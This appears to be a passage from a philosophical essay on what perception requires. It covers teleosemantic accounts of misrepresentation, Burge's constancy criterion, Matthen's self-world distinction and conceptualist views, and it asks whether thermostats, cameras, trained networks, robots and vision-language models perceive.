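Suppose the animal hears 1,000 rustles, with *p* at 2% each time. If its detector fires at every rustle, the animal escapes 20 predators and flees from nothing 980 times, for a total loss of 980. If the detector never fires, the loss is 2,000. Firing every time is the best policy, even though 98% of the alarms are false. By biological standards this detector is working perfectly, so one cannot define an inaccurate state as one produced by a detector that is working badly.

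Papineau considers a similar case, in which monkeys call "eagle" at almost any passing cloud, and denies that it is a problem for teleosemantics. A trait can have a function that it rarely fulfils. Sperm have the function of fertilising an egg, even though most die without doing so. Likewise, natural selection preserved the detector because of its 20 correct alarms, since the 980 false ones bring the animal no benefit. An alarm therefore fulfils its function only when a predator is there, which is also when it is accurate.

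This answers the argument from frequency, but Burge has a harder case. He imagines a predator detector whose frequent false alarms are themselves beneficial because they make the animal stronger and more agile. Papineau discusses a human parallel, the suggestion that most people overrate their social standing and are more enterprising as a result. He replies that such a belief has two functions. It boosts confidence, which it can do even when false, and it guides people towards whatever they currently want, which requires it to be true. Someone who enters a popularity contest for a $100 prize because they overrate their popularity will probably not win the money.

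This reply applies less clearly to a simple animal, whose detector may serve no wider set of wants. We would need a reason to say that escape fixes what the alarm means and exercise does not. A plausible reason is that only the escapes explain why the alarm depends on anything in the surroundings, since an alarm that went off at random would provide just as much exercise.

It is also hard to say whether a sensor state is wrong when it exaggerates in a useful way. *Perception, Representation, Realism and Function* (Springle, 2019) describes Kathleen Akins's argument that the function of the human temperature sense is not to represent temperatures accurately. Akins held that most senses track how the body is being affected, and called them "narcissistic". A functionalist can reply that the receptors in the skin represent something other than temperature, such as a threat to the skin. But if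 we can always revise our account of what a state represents to fit its useful effects, then no consistently useful state could be consistently wrong.

Millikan's favourite example, the dance of the honeybee, shows how this happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, a dance at *x* degrees from the vertical with a run of *y* centimetres represents nectar at *x* degrees from the direction of the sun and at a distance of *k* × *y*. We have to find the constant *k* by experiment. If all the bees began to make runs 20% shorter, and their followers adjusted by flying further for each centimetre, we would give *k* a new value rather than say that the bees now understated every distance.

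That seems right for bees but less so for people. Someone might see every cliff as higher than it is, which would keep them away from the edge but mislead them when they chose a rope. Papineau's account suggests that this counts as an error because a visual state that guides many kinds of behaviour with different ends represents the condition that would let all of them succeed. The thermostat's state guides only one kind of behaviour, so no other behaviour could fail and reveal an exaggeration.

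Burge is right that a state can be inaccurate even when the system that produced it works as well as possible. Functionalists can agree, because they need function only to determine what would make the state accurate. Springle instead suggests giving perceptual states conditions of appropriateness rather than accuracy. On that view, an alarm could be appropriate when the risk of a predator is 2%, even if no predator is there.

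### Where an artefact gets its functions

An engineer gave the thermostat's strip its function, but people can use a device for something its designer never intended. Suppose a company builds a motion sensor to switch on porch lights, and a shopkeeper mounts it over a door to count customers. When a dog walks in, the sensor responds as the manufacturer intended, but the shopkeeper's count is wrong. Whether the sensor's state is wrong depends on whether we judge it by the manufacturer's purpose or the shopkeeper's.

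In both cases, a person supplies the purpose. Dretske accepted in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that the bimetallic strip in a thermostat represents the temperature, but he held that it does so only because a person gave it the job of indicating the temperature. This kind of representation can't explain how representation first arises, because it depends on people who can already represent what they want.

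In *Machines and the mental* (1985), Dretske argued more generally that even the most sophisticated computers of the time lacked something essential to rational agents, and not just skill or knowledge. They manipulated symbols, but the symbols' meaning made no difference to what the machines did. For example, a payroll program would run the same way if its numbers stood for rainfall.

*Explaining Behavior* argues that a state's content helps explain behaviour only if learning gave the state control over that behaviour because of what the state indicates. After a young jay eats a monarch butterfly and vomits, the sight of a similar butterfly makes it turn away because, in its experience, that sight went with a foul meal. The bend in a thermostat's bimetallic strip also starts the boiler because of what it indicates, but that control came from an engineer who understood such strips rather than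 from learning.

### Trained networks

Training seems to supply what Dretske found missing. Consider an image classifier with an internal unit that becomes active when a picture contains whiskers. A number called the loss, *L*, measures how far the classifier's answers are from the labels that people gave the pictures. After each batch of pictures, the training program changes every weight *w* by a small step:

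new *w* = *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

The fraction is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight, and *η* sets the size of the step. If whiskers usually accompany the label "cat", strengthening the connection from the whisker unit to the "cat" score lowers the loss, so the program strengthens it. The unit then influences the answer because its activity was correlated with cats, and no engineer had to know that the unit existed.

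Patrick Butlin draws a similar conclusion in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022). He argues that trained systems meet Dretske's criteria for agency because they learn to produce particular outputs in response to particular inputs. He applies this to both supervised learning, which corrects each output against a given answer, and reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system according to rewards. But he thinks only reinforcement learning is sensitive to the effects of a system's outputs, and he denies that supervised systems are agents.

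Several theorists already accept that conditioning and other kinds of learning can create functions, because what matters to them is that a feature is present because of its earlier effects. The weight on the whisker connection meets that description. This is a reply to the objection that training is not really selection because it usually improves a single network by calculation instead of breeding many variants and discarding the worst. People also choose the labels and the loss, but that need not make the resulting function theirs. A dog trainer decides what to reward, and few people conclude that the dog's learned responses are only about things from the trainer's point of view.

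Dretske's strict definition of indication is a bigger obstacle. A state can acquire the function of indicating cats only if it indicates them during learning, which on his definition means it never occurs without a cat present. Networks make errors throughout training, so almost none of their states would qualify. Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues in *Indication and adaptation* that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails anyway, but that its failure points towards a better theory. Millikan's theory suits networks better because it requires only that the state corresponded to its object often enough to be useful.

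The distality problem also returns in a new form for classifiers, because training compares their answers with labels and never with animals. Suppose the people who labelled the pictures called every fox a dog. A network that answers "dog" to a fox has done what lowered the loss in training. It is wrong if its state represents dogs, but right if the state represents whatever the labellers would call a dog. Or suppose every cat in the training pictures sat on a sofa, and the network learned to respond to sofas. Shown an empty sofa, it answers "cat". On an account like Millikan's, this could be an error, because the answer succeeded in training only when the picture had a cat in it. On an account like Neander's, the internal state represents a sofa and is correct, even though the word "cat" is false of the picture.

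A robot can have a closer connection to distal objects. If reinforcement learning rewards it for putting a cup on a shelf, its success depends on where the cup is, and its states can acquire the function of tracking the cup. But a vision-language-action model usually learns from recordings, and its loss depends on how closely its commands match the recorded ones, whether or not anything reaches the shelf. In this training, the model's only connection to real cups is through the people or robots that made the recordings.

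All these verdicts depend on history, which some philosophers find hard to accept. Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical copy of himself that forms by accident. Teleosemantics implies that Swampman has no perceptions or beliefs, because nothing selected his brain states for anything. Dretske accepted this. He imagined a storm in a junkyard assembling a duplicate of his old car, except that its fuel gauge didn't move with the fuel. He argued that we couldn't call the gauge broken, because nobody had designed it to do anything. On this view, a network with randomly generated weights that happened to match those of a trained classifier would give the same answers but could not be wrong about anything. A copy of the trained network's file is different, because its weights came from training.

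A trained network therefore has a better claim than an ordinary thermostat to states that can be wrong in their own right, although it is often unclear what they would be wrong about. Only experiments on the network can show whether a particular internal state is of this kind. But the network's advantage comes from learning, and a thermostat can learn too. Suppose a thermostat has a single adjustable weight, which sets how strongly its metal strip influences the boiler, and the weight changes each time someone in the room presses a button marked "too cold" or "too hot". After a few weeks, the strip controls the boiler partly because its bending has coincided with the room being cold. By Dretske's standard, this thermostat has a state whose content helps explain what it does, but few people would say that it perceives the cold.

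## Constancy and the difference between self and world

Burge and Matthen each propose a requirement for perception that even a thermostat that learns does not meet. Burge thinks a perceiver must separate the things around it from the changing effects those things have on its senses. Matthen thinks a perceiver must sense things as distinct from itself. Neither requires beliefs or concepts, and Burge accuses philosophers who do require them of over-intellectualising perception.

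### Seeing how big a distant thing is

Burge presents his theory in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) and returns to it in *Perception: First Form of Mind* (2022). He defines perception as "a sensory capacity for objectified representation" (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). An objectified state is about something beyond the perceiver's sensory surfaces, such as the shape of a mug rather than the pattern of light on the retina. One element of the state singles out a particular thing, such as the mug, and another attributes a property to it, such as roundness. If the mug is actually oval, the state is inaccurate.

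The difficulty is that many different scenes could send the same light to the eye. An object of height *S* at a distance *D* takes up a visual angle of

*θ* = 2 arctan(*S* / 2*D*)

if the line of sight meets its middle. For an adult 1.8 m tall at 10 m, *S*/2*D* is 0.09 and the angle is about 10.3 degrees. For a child 0.9 m tall at 5 m, *S*/2*D* is again 0.09, so the angle is the same. The height of the image alone cannot tell the viewer which of them is there. Burge calls this the underdetermination problem.

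A 1.8 m adult standing 10 m away and a 0.9 m child standing 5 m away subtend about the same visual angle *θ*. A visual system can work out each person's height *S* if it knows their distance *D*, because *S* = 2*D* tan(*θ*/2). One cue to distance is where the feet meet the ground. If the viewer's eyes are 1.6 m above flat ground, the adult's feet appear arctan(1.6/10), or about 9 degrees, below the horizon, and the child's feet appear about 18 degrees below it. A visual system that uses this angle can calculate that the adult is 10 m away and 1.8 m tall, and that the child is 5 m away and 0.9 m tall. Other cues include the slight difference between the images in the two eyes.

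The method works only if the ground is flat. Suppose the child stands 5 m away on a glass platform 0.8 m high that the viewer doesn't notice. The child's feet are 0.8 m below the viewer's eyes, which puts them 9 degrees below the horizon, and the whole outline matches that of the adult at 10 m. The system will represent a person 1.8 m tall. In Burge's account this is an error even though nothing in the eye or brain has broken down. A process that usually gives the right answer has run in a scene where its assumption is false.

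Burge calls the regularities in these processes formation principles. The visual system operates in accordance with these principles without representing them, just as the planets do with Kepler's laws. The perceiver doesn't apply the principles either, even unconsciously.

Size constancy is the capacity to see an adult as the same height at 10 m and at 20 m. Similar constancies exist for colour under changing light and for shape from changing angles. Burge considers constancies "certainly sufficient" for perception and conjectures that they are also necessary. Many animals have them. *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, by Adams and Maher, quotes Peter Schulte's description of experiments showing that frogs usually ignore small spots cast by large things far away but respond to large spots cast by small things close by. The frog's response depends more on the size of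 the object than on the size of its image, although scientists once thought that certain cells in its retina simply detected small dark moving spots.

### Constancy and invariance

Engineers often enlarge and shrink the pictures used to train an image classifier so that the network learns to give the same label at every size. The network may then label both a toy car close to the camera and a real car across the street as "car". It has become invariant to size, which means that changes in size make no difference to its output. This differs from size constancy, because the network doesn't represent the size of either car.

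Let *x* = *g*(*s*, *c*) be the stimulation that a property *s* produces under viewing conditions *c*. A system *f* is invariant to the conditions if

*f*(*g*(*s*, *c*)) = *f*(*g*(*s*, *c′*))

for any two conditions *c* and *c′*. The simplest way to meet this requirement is to discard whatever varies. A system with constancy instead takes the conditions into account in working out *s*, as when the viewer uses distance to work out height. People often notice the conditions as well as the property. As Ganson, Bronner and Kerr, in *Burge’s Defense of Perceptual Content*, point out, the shaded part of a white surface looks different from the rest without looking a different colour.

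A system's mistakes are more informative than a steady output, which either kind of system can produce. Illusions can be evidence of constancy because a system that uses distance to judge size will misjudge the child on the glass platform in a predictable direction, and we wouldn't expect that mistake from a system that has discarded distance.

The line between perception and registration is less clear when the stimulation itself contains something that stays the same. If a page reflects 90% of the light that falls on it and the desk reflects 30%, the page sends three times as much light to the eye as the desk does, at noon or at dusk. A brain could respond to this ratio without estimating the strength of the light. But the ratio would also be 3 to 1 if the page reflected 30% and the desk 10%, so it gives only relative shades. One theory of how people see specific shades, by Alan Gilchrist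 and colleagues (1999), adds a rule that the surface sending the most light is white. The rule resolves the ambiguity, but it produces illusions when that surface is not white.

### Does a camera perceive?

Digital cameras use rules of this kind to correct colours. Suppose a yellowish bulb has a strength of 1.0 in red, 0.8 in green and 0.5 in blue. White paper that reflects 90% of each colour gives readings of 0.90, 0.72 and 0.45, so it would look yellow in an uncorrected photograph. A simple correction method assumes that the surfaces in a scene average out to grey. If they reflect 40% of each colour on average, the average readings are 0.40, 0.32 and 0.20. Dividing the paper's readings by these averages gives 2.25 for each colour, so the paper comes out neutral, as it would in daylight.

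In a room with red walls, the averages might be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 even in white light. The same calculation then gives 1.5, 3 and 3, and the paper comes out bluish green. More recent methods train a neural network to estimate the colour of the light, but these also make mistakes. *Boosting Illuminant Estimation in Deep Color Constancy through Enhancing Brightness Robustness* (2025) describes a simulated scene in which two lights of the same colour, placed to produce different brightness, led to inconsistent estimates of that colour.

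The camera's output tracks the colour of a distant surface as the light changes, and it is wrong when an assumption about the scene is false. If constancies are sufficient for perception, it seems to follow that the camera perceives colour. Automatic gain is an easier case for Burge because it keeps the output steady without estimating any property of the surfaces. It brightens a dim picture until the average brightness is right.

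Burge could reply that white balance changes the whole picture at once and doesn't attribute whiteness to any particular thing. That is true of the basic method, but many phones also find faces and adjust the colour of the skin. He could also say that a perceptual state must belong to the whole individual, and a camera has no activities of its own for such a state to serve. Or he could exclude the camera without considering constancy, because he counts a state as sensory only if it serves a biological function. That would also exclude the driverless car and every other artefact, however good its constancies. Anyone who thinks that training can give a network functions of its own, as some teleosemantic theories suggest, has little reason to accept this last reply.

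### Smell, pain and distance

Burge doubts that smell is a form of perception. Salmon cross thousands of miles of ocean and rely largely on smell to find the stream where they hatched. Burge grants that their sense of smell mimics direction constancy, but says it isn't genuine constancy because, as far as anyone knows, no state of that system gives both the direction and the distance of an object. In his view, a fish that must swim about comparing successive sniffs does not locate anything by smell at a single moment.

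The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this requires smell to work like vision. Salmon can pick out the odour of their home stream from a shifting mixture, remember it through years at sea, and respond to it as a sign of the stream. That looks like treating something as the same through changes in stimulation, even though the fish cannot tell from one sniff how far away the stream is. Burge replies that there is no true constancy without genuine representation. But constancy was supposed to show which states are genuine representations. If we must know that a system represents before we can credit it with constancy, constancy can't settle disputed cases such as the salmon or the camera.

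Burge says that pains are neither accurate nor inaccurate, so he needs a notion of constancy that excludes them. He also says that people see distance with constancy, because a red circle and a blue square in the same place look equally far away. Ganson and colleagues reply that by this standard many other experiences would qualify, including pains. The taste of juniper in gin stays the same through slight dilutions, and a burning pain still feels like burning when the heat changes a little. Psychologists usually mean something stricter by constancy. Lightness constancy requires the visual system to separate the contribution of the light from that of the surface, and distance doesn't involve two such contributions.

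People can also see distance without any guesswork about the scene. When both eyes look at a nearby point, they turn inwards, and the brain has information about how far each has turned. If the eyes are 6.3 cm apart and their lines of sight meet straight ahead at an angle of 3.6 degrees, the point is 0.0315 / tan(1.8°), or about 1 metre, away. Burge treats this as a model case of perception. He correctly argues that the angles don't guarantee that there is an object at that point, but they do determine how far away the point is.

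If perceiving required a system to make up for missing information, it would also follow, oddly, that a driverless car stops perceiving distance when it switches from a single camera to lidar, just as it begins to measure distance better. The car needs assumptions to work out how far away a lorry is from a single camera, but it needs hardly any with lidar, because a pulse that returns after 67 billionths of a second has travelled to something 10 m away and back.

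Fruit flies are a possible counterexample to the claim that constancies are sufficient for perception. A fly turns in the direction the scene moves. When it turns left by itself, the scene sweeps right across its eyes, and if the fly responded to that, it would turn back again. It can avoid this by adding its own movement to the movement of the image. A turn of 10 degrees to the left and an image shift of 10 degrees to the right sum to zero, so the world has stayed still. Psychologists count this as direction constancy. Burge describes similar cases as "computation without representation", because the fly's signals to its own muscles supply the size of its turn. Ganson and colleagues call it ad hoc to exclude such cases from perception. The exclusion does follow from Burge's view that perception begins where the available information is insufficient, but the example of the two eyes is a reason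 to doubt that view.

### Whether the science needs accuracy

Burge's main argument for constancy comes from perceptual psychology. In an interview he published with Muñoz-Suárez, he says that this science explains how people see the world accurately and when they fall into illusions. He says that the job of a perceptual state is "to get something right, not to get something done", and that descriptions of biological function or information are too general to replace psychology's explanations.

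Ganson and colleagues deny that constancy gives accuracy this role in explaining behaviour. Dretske pointed out that a thermostat's strip would start the boiler whatever its bend meant. They extend this point to bacteria that swim towards warmth, and then to any animal that responds to a constancy with a fixed instinctive movement. Suppose a frog could not help snapping at whatever its visual system registered as small. Constancy would explain how the frog picks out small things at different distances. But the frog would go on snapping even if all small things became poisonous, so what its visual state means makes no difference to its behaviour.

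This objection may require too much of a perceptual state. Burge can say that accuracy explains why the snap catches the fly, even if it doesn't explain why the frog snaps at all. The tongue will miss if the frog has the distance wrong.

Springle reports, however, that scientists who study frogs rarely describe the frog's brain states as having content or being in error, and instead ask whether a response is appropriate. She also describes Active Vision, an approach to computer vision in which engineers build a system for one visually guided task. Such a system can turn a surveillance camera to follow a suspect without identifying what it is following. In her view, the constancies of simple animals may be capacities to respond reliably in varied conditions rather than to describe the world. Accuracy still matters in the camera example, though, because the system must get the target's direction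 right.

Human constancy is also less complete than textbook examples suggest. Franz Hillebrand found in 1902 that people who arranged black cords on a table to look parallel set them further apart at the far end. If vision corrected fully for distance, truly parallel cords would look parallel. V. R. Carlson's 1977 review found that people tend to correct for distance fully or too little when asked how big an object looks, but fully or too much when asked how big it really is. Carl Granrud argued in 2004 that beyond about 3 metres the full correction comes from judgement, which children learn to make between the ages of five and ten.

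Burge can accept this as long as vision itself does some of the correcting. Adams and Maher think the shortfall reveals a worse problem, that the mechanisms can't respond to their own mistakes. They compare a window that should be shut with a person who tells himself to shut up. Both can fail to do what they should, but only the person can do something about it. In their view, a system's errors count as its own inaccuracies only if it can change what it does in response to them. They suggest that vervet monkeys might qualify, because some evidence suggests that adults punish infants for false alarm calls.

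The requirement conflates being wrong with being able to correct the error. Someone who could never give up a belief could still hold a false one. Machines can also meet the requirement fairly easily. If a driverless car's software predicts that a cyclist will be 20 m away and the next reading is 21 m, it might revise its estimate to 20.4 m and change how much weight it gives its predictions. Many people who doubt that the car perceives would still doubt it after learning this.

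Adams and Maher have a better point about shivering, which has the function of indicating that the core of the body is too cold. An animal may shiver when it isn't too cold, so shivering can be mistaken in the same sense as a constancy can. Burge says that constancies differ because they separate reality from appearance. But the image on the retina isn't an appearance, because it is as real as the table that casts it and, as Burge himself holds, doesn't represent anything. A constancy separates a distant thing from a nearby one, and Burge needs to explain why only states about the distant thing can be accurate.

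### Tests on neural networks

In 2022, Flachot and colleagues trained neural networks to identify the surface colours of computer-generated objects under many different lights. The networks' colour constancy remained high under unfamiliar lights but fell when the researchers removed cues from the surrounding scene. This suggests that the networks used the scene to compensate for the lighting, but the researchers had trained them for exactly this task. Vision-language models are a more interesting case because their developers mostly train them for other tasks.

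Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested 155 models on colour, size and shape constancy. Most of the test items were photographs or videos, and 25 came from classic psychology experiments. The paper gives the total number of items as 236 in some places and 253 in another. With outliers removed, mean accuracy was 72.3% for shape, 58.8% for colour and 58.4% for size. The best models of the time, including GPT-4o, exceeded 90% overall, while some small ones scored below 20%. On average, accuracy rose by 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the number of parameters, the adjustable weights of a network.

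These scores are hard to interpret because a model may answer correctly from prior knowledge rather than from the image. Plates are nearly always round, so a model that recognises a plate photographed from the side can answer that it is round, regardless of how its visual network processed the ellipse in the image. Sun and colleagues ask whether the models have a real capacity to handle physical changes or only reflect regularities in their training data. Granrud raised a similar question about adults who judge size correctly at a distance, though his concern was reasoning rather than recall.

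*Why Far Looks Up* (2026) describes a test in which size can be a misleading cue to distance. Each scene contains two objects whose sizes add up to 0.4, so the nearer one shrinks as the farther one grows. At one end of the range the farther object is smaller, as people would expect, and at the other it is larger. Models that relied on size to judge distance became clearly less accurate as the farther object grew. This predictable illusion shows that the models had not simply discarded size. But size constancy requires a system to keep size and distance separate, and these models seem to have treated size as a sign of distance without doing so.

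The most careful comparison with people concerns materials. A metal ball can look dull in one light and shiny in another, so recognising the metal requires allowing for the lighting and the object's shape. *AppCon-Bench* (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, 2026) used computer-rendered objects in 135 materials, ten shapes and six kinds of lighting, and gave 3,000 trials to 420 people and 12 openly available models. In the simplest task, the viewer sees a reference object and must say which of two others has the same material when either the lighting or the shape has changed. Guessing would score 50%.

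| | Overall | Lighting changed | Shape changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.2% | 77.3% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, the best model | 77.0% | 79.9% | 74.1% |

The best model did slightly better than people when the lighting changed and clearly worse when the shape changed. Two versions of an older model, LLaVA-1.6, scored 49.9%. The trials that were hard for people tended to be hard for the best models too.

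Matching doesn't require constancy in the narrower sense, because a system that discarded the lighting could still match materials well. But when Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues asked which of two objects looked glossier, the best models' answers shifted with the lighting in much the same way as people's did, which wouldn't happen in a fully invariant system. The researchers also report that extra pictures for context helped people and models with difficult trials. However, they chose the trials on which each had done worst without context, and some of those scores would probably have risen on a second attempt anyway.

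If partial constancy for surfaces is enough for perception, some vision-language models arguably perceive surfaces. Burge could reject this because he requires the constancy to be in the visual processing rather than in later judgement, and the tests record only a model's answers.

### Sensing something as other than oneself

Matthen instead says that a subject perceives a thing when it senses that thing as distinct from itself, and he calls the result an othering impression. A person who holds a heavy ball feels it as something that would drop if they let go. Someone who hears a squeal outside the window hears it as coming from a place they could approach. In both cases the thing appears in a space that also contains the person's body, and the person could act on it.

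He traces these impressions to two kinds of spatial framework. One is the body schema, a running record of where the limbs are and what they could reach or bump into. It lets a person sit down on a crowded train without touching the next passenger. The other is a cognitive map, which gives the distances and directions of things from one another and from the perceiver.

According to Matthen, plants sense without constancy or a distinction between self and world, but he doesn't think they are simple. When a stem senses gravity and bends upwards, a separate process straightens the part above the bend. Wheat shoots respond to sums of stimuli and to differences between them over time. The sensitive plant *Mimosa pudica* closes its leaves when disturbed, but responds less after many identical drops of water.

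None of this requires the plant to sense anything as outside itself. Gravity is external to the stem, and the sinking bodies in the stem's cells may even represent the direction of gravity, but a plant can represent something external without representing it *as* external. A pea tendril can store a touch in the dark, which changes how it later responds to light, without recording where the object was.

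The Venus flytrap seems at first to be a counterexample, since it closes on an insect. Matthen shows that a short program would produce the same behaviour:

1. If the trap is at rest and something disturbs a trigger hair, go on alert.
2. If the trap is on alert and something disturbs a trigger hair, snap shut.
3. If about 20 seconds pass on alert, return to rest.

The program doesn't represent an insect or a location. Roots don't need a map to grow around a rock either. A root can grow towards higher concentrations of food and, when a rock blocks it, follow a gradient of moisture or pressure instead. Random movements can also carry it past the rock.

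An animal that pursues a distant target has a harder problem because it may have to lose sight of the target to reach it. In 1946, Edward Tolman and colleagues trained rats to reach food through a roundabout maze, then replaced the maze with passages that fanned out in all directions. The rats ran more or less straight towards the food. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman (1985) led a blind child of 31 months from her mother to a table and back, then from her mother to a basket and back. The child could then walk almost directly from the table to the basket, a route she had never taken. No smell or sound from the basket guided her. If the table were 3 m north of her mother and the basket 4 m east, she would need to combine the two journeys to work out that the basket was 4 m east and 3 m south of the table. A jumping spider that makes a detour out of sight of its prey has a similar task.

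### Which machines have a place in their own world?

An image classifier has no body and no position, so it fails Matthen's test even if its constancies are excellent. A vision-language model can produce the sentence "The cup is to the left of the plate," but "left" may mean only the left of the picture. The model would produce the same sentence for a photograph taken years ago in another country.

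A driverless car does much better. It records where it is, how wide it is and where other things are in relation to it, and it can plan a route round a parked lorry that hides the road beyond. Many industrial robots also calculate the position of their own parts. Take an arm with sections 0.4 m and 0.3 m long, the first raised 30 degrees and the second bent a further 60 degrees. The hand is at

*x* = 0.4 cos 30° + 0.3 cos 90° ≈ 0.35 m
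*y* = 0.4 sin 30° + 0.3 sin 90° = 0.50 m

from the shoulder. If the robot's camera places a cup at 0.50 m on both axes, the hand must move 0.15 m forwards. The robot has located the cup and part of itself in the same space, in a form that it can use to act.

Matthen contrasts animals with plants in his paper and doesn't discuss machines. According to its title, only animals perceive, but a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a flat and finds its way back to its charger seems to meet his criterion. The position marked "robot" in its software is more than a label, because it changes when the wheels turn and the planner keeps it clear of the walls. Matthen could still deny that this amounts to a sense of self, but then his criterion must require something beyond a spatial framework that guides movement, and he doesn't specify what in his account of animals.

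The criterion may also be too strict, since people can see their own hands. A hand is part of the person who sees it, so the criterion, read literally, implies that they don't perceive it because they don't sense it as distinct from themselves. Matthen could answer that they see the hand in the same space as other things, at a certain distance from the eyes. That is reasonable, but it relies more on the hand's location than on its being distinct from the perceiver.

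Vision-language-action models are harder to classify. Such a model might bring a gripper to a cup by working out where the gripper and the cup are, or it might nudge the arm in whatever direction makes the cup look larger and more central, which would be closer to how a root grows toward moisture. On a clear table, the arm could move the same way under either method. An engineer could tell them apart by putting a box in front of the cup after the model has seen it, so that the gripper must first move away from the cup, or by fitting a gripper 10 cm longer and checking whether the arm stops 10 cm sooner.

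## Whether perception requires concepts and beliefs

A robot vacuum cleaner can locate a chair leg and steer round it without having any idea what a chair is. Neither Burge nor Matthen would hold that against it. Other philosophers would, because they think that a creature must be able to think about the world in order to perceive it. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. To perceive is to take things to be some way, for example to take a ball to be red.
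2. Taking things to be some way requires concepts, such as the concept *red*.
3. Having a concept requires inferential links between beliefs, such as the link from "it is scarlet" to "it is red".
4. A system without beliefs therefore does not perceive.

Few philosophers defend every step, and they mean different things by "taking" and "concept". The argument is appealing largely because it explains why a thermostat doesn't perceive. Its main drawback is that it may also imply that newborn babies and spiders don't perceive.

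### Brandom's parrot

In "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars asked what distinguishes people who observe things from devices that merely react to them. Robert Brandom, in *The Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation*, reads him as saying that people who observe red things can both respond to them reliably and take part in what Sellars called the game of giving and asking for reasons.

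Many things respond reliably to their surroundings. Iron rusts in some environments and not in others, and a land mine explodes when someone steps on it. Brandom imagines a parrot that has learned to say "That's red" exactly when a human observer would. People could use the parrot to detect red things, as they would use a gauge. But the parrot doesn't treat "That's red" as following from "That's scarlet", as implying "That's coloured" or as ruling out "That's green". In Brandom's view, it therefore has no concept of red, and its words mean nothing to it.

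It follows that nobody could have just one concept. In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, Brandom compares grasping a single concept to "the sound of one hand clapping". A language also could not consist only of observation reports, because a report has content only if the speaker can reason from it. Adapting a saying of Kant's, Brandom says that responses to the world are blind without inferences, and that inferences are empty without responses to the world.

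Brandom requires mastery of only some of a concept's inferential links. So suppose the trainer also rewards the parrot for saying "coloured" after "red" and for squawking when someone calls a red ball green. The parrot now makes some of the right transitions, but a critic can say that the trainer has only added more conditioned responses. Brandom could answer that making a claim means committing oneself to it, so others may ask for reasons and the speaker may have to give them or withdraw the claim. This excludes the parrot, but it makes the requirement very strong, because concepts now depend on a practice of holding one another to account.

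Brandom is also writing mainly about knowledge. He accepts that the parrot senses things, which he calls sentience, and denies only that it understands them, which he calls sapience. His argument gives a good reason to deny that the parrot observes *that* the ball is red, but a much weaker reason to deny that it sees the ball.

### Concepts within experience

In *Mind and World* (1994), John McDowell asks how seeing something could justify a belief. He argues that if experience were only an impact of the world on the senses, it could cause a belief and perhaps excuse the believer, but it couldn't give the believer a reason. He concludes that experience already involves concepts. He takes both experience and thought to be conceptual, but experience to be passive and thought active (Nes, Sundberg and Watzl, *The perception/cognition distinction*, 2021). For example, a person can choose to think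 about frost, but can't choose whether a window looks white to them.

McDowell accepts that other animals are sensitive to their surroundings but denies that they have experience of the human kind. He later gave up the idea that experience has the structure of a proposition. This brought him closer to Burge, who compares perceptions to noun phrases, but McDowell still held that the content of experience is conceptual.

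In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans described an informational system that people share with other animals and that carries information about objects. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge reads Evans as holding that an informational state becomes perceptual only when it combines with a framework of concepts and propositions. On this view, a dog and its owner might both walk round a puddle because of similar informational states, but only the owner's state would also be an input to a system that thinks and reasons. Burge objects that Evans relies on two unstated and unsound arguments, one linking perception to consciousness and the other linking consciousness to propositional thought.

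John Haugeland's "Objective Perception" starts from the difference between recognising something and responding to it. Adams and Maher quote his point that it is possible to misrecognise a thing, "whereas a response is just whatever response it is". Haugeland thought that a perceiver must hold things to a standard, which he explained using chess. According to *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, he separated a player's everyday skills, such as recognising the pieces and telling a diagonal from a straight line, from the ability to tell whether what happens on the board follows the rules. If a bishop seems to have moved straight ahead, a player with both kinds of skill knows that something is wrong. She may have misread the board, or her opponent may have cheated. A camera that only labels pieces would record the bishop on its new square without detecting a problem.

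An ordinary chess program also rejects illegal moves, so detecting violations can't be all that Haugeland had in mind. He complained that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn, and it makes no difference to the program whether the game remains chess. It is also less obvious that seeing frost requires a commitment to upholding standards, because frost forms on a window whatever standards anyone upholds, whereas bishops exist only because players uphold the rules of chess.

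### Perceiving as acquiring beliefs

The philosopher David Armstrong connected perception with belief for a different reason. He wrote in 1968 that perception is "nothing but the acquiring of true or false beliefs" about the current state of one's body and surroundings. Sanhueza Rodríguez (2020), in *The Ontological Importance of Being a Perceptual Attitude*, argues that views like Armstrong's were meant to avoid sense data, the private mental objects that earlier philosophers had introduced partly to explain illusions. Those philosophers reasoned that when a straight stick looks bent in water, the viewer must be aware of something bent, and since the stick isn't bent, the bent thing must be in the mind. Armstrong could say instead that the viewer acquires a false belief that the stick is bent, which doesn't require a bent object.

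In *Seeing and Knowing* (1969), Dretske argued that people can see a thing without acquiring any belief about it. A man searching a cluttered desk for his keys might look straight at them and move on. When he finds them there later, he may well say that he must have seen them without noticing. Armstrong could reply that the man did acquire a belief, perhaps about something shiny, or that he never saw the keys at all. Both replies are harder to defend when someone glances at a shelf of 200 books. Most of the spines are in plain view, and it seems unlikely that the person forms a belief about each of them.

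The Müller-Lyer figure, a more direct counterexample, consists of two equally long lines, one with arrowheads at its ends and the other with fins that open outwards. The line with the fins looks longer, even to people who have measured both. If seeing the lines as unequal were the same as believing them unequal, these people would hold contradictory beliefs, yet they are not irrational.

Armstrong's answer was that the viewer has an inclination to believe, which other beliefs hold in check. Sellars's story about John, who works in a tie shop, suggests a similar answer. As Brandom retells it, John starts to mistake blue ties for green ones after the shop installs electric lights. After discovering the problem, he learns to say "It looks green", which shows his usual disposition to call the tie green but holds back from claiming that it is green.

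A psychologist who has shown the Müller-Lyer figure to students for years may no longer have any inclination to believe that the lines differ in length, yet they still look unequal to her. It is also natural to say that newcomers are inclined to believe the lines are unequal *because* they look unequal. Someone who identifies the look with the inclination can't give this explanation.

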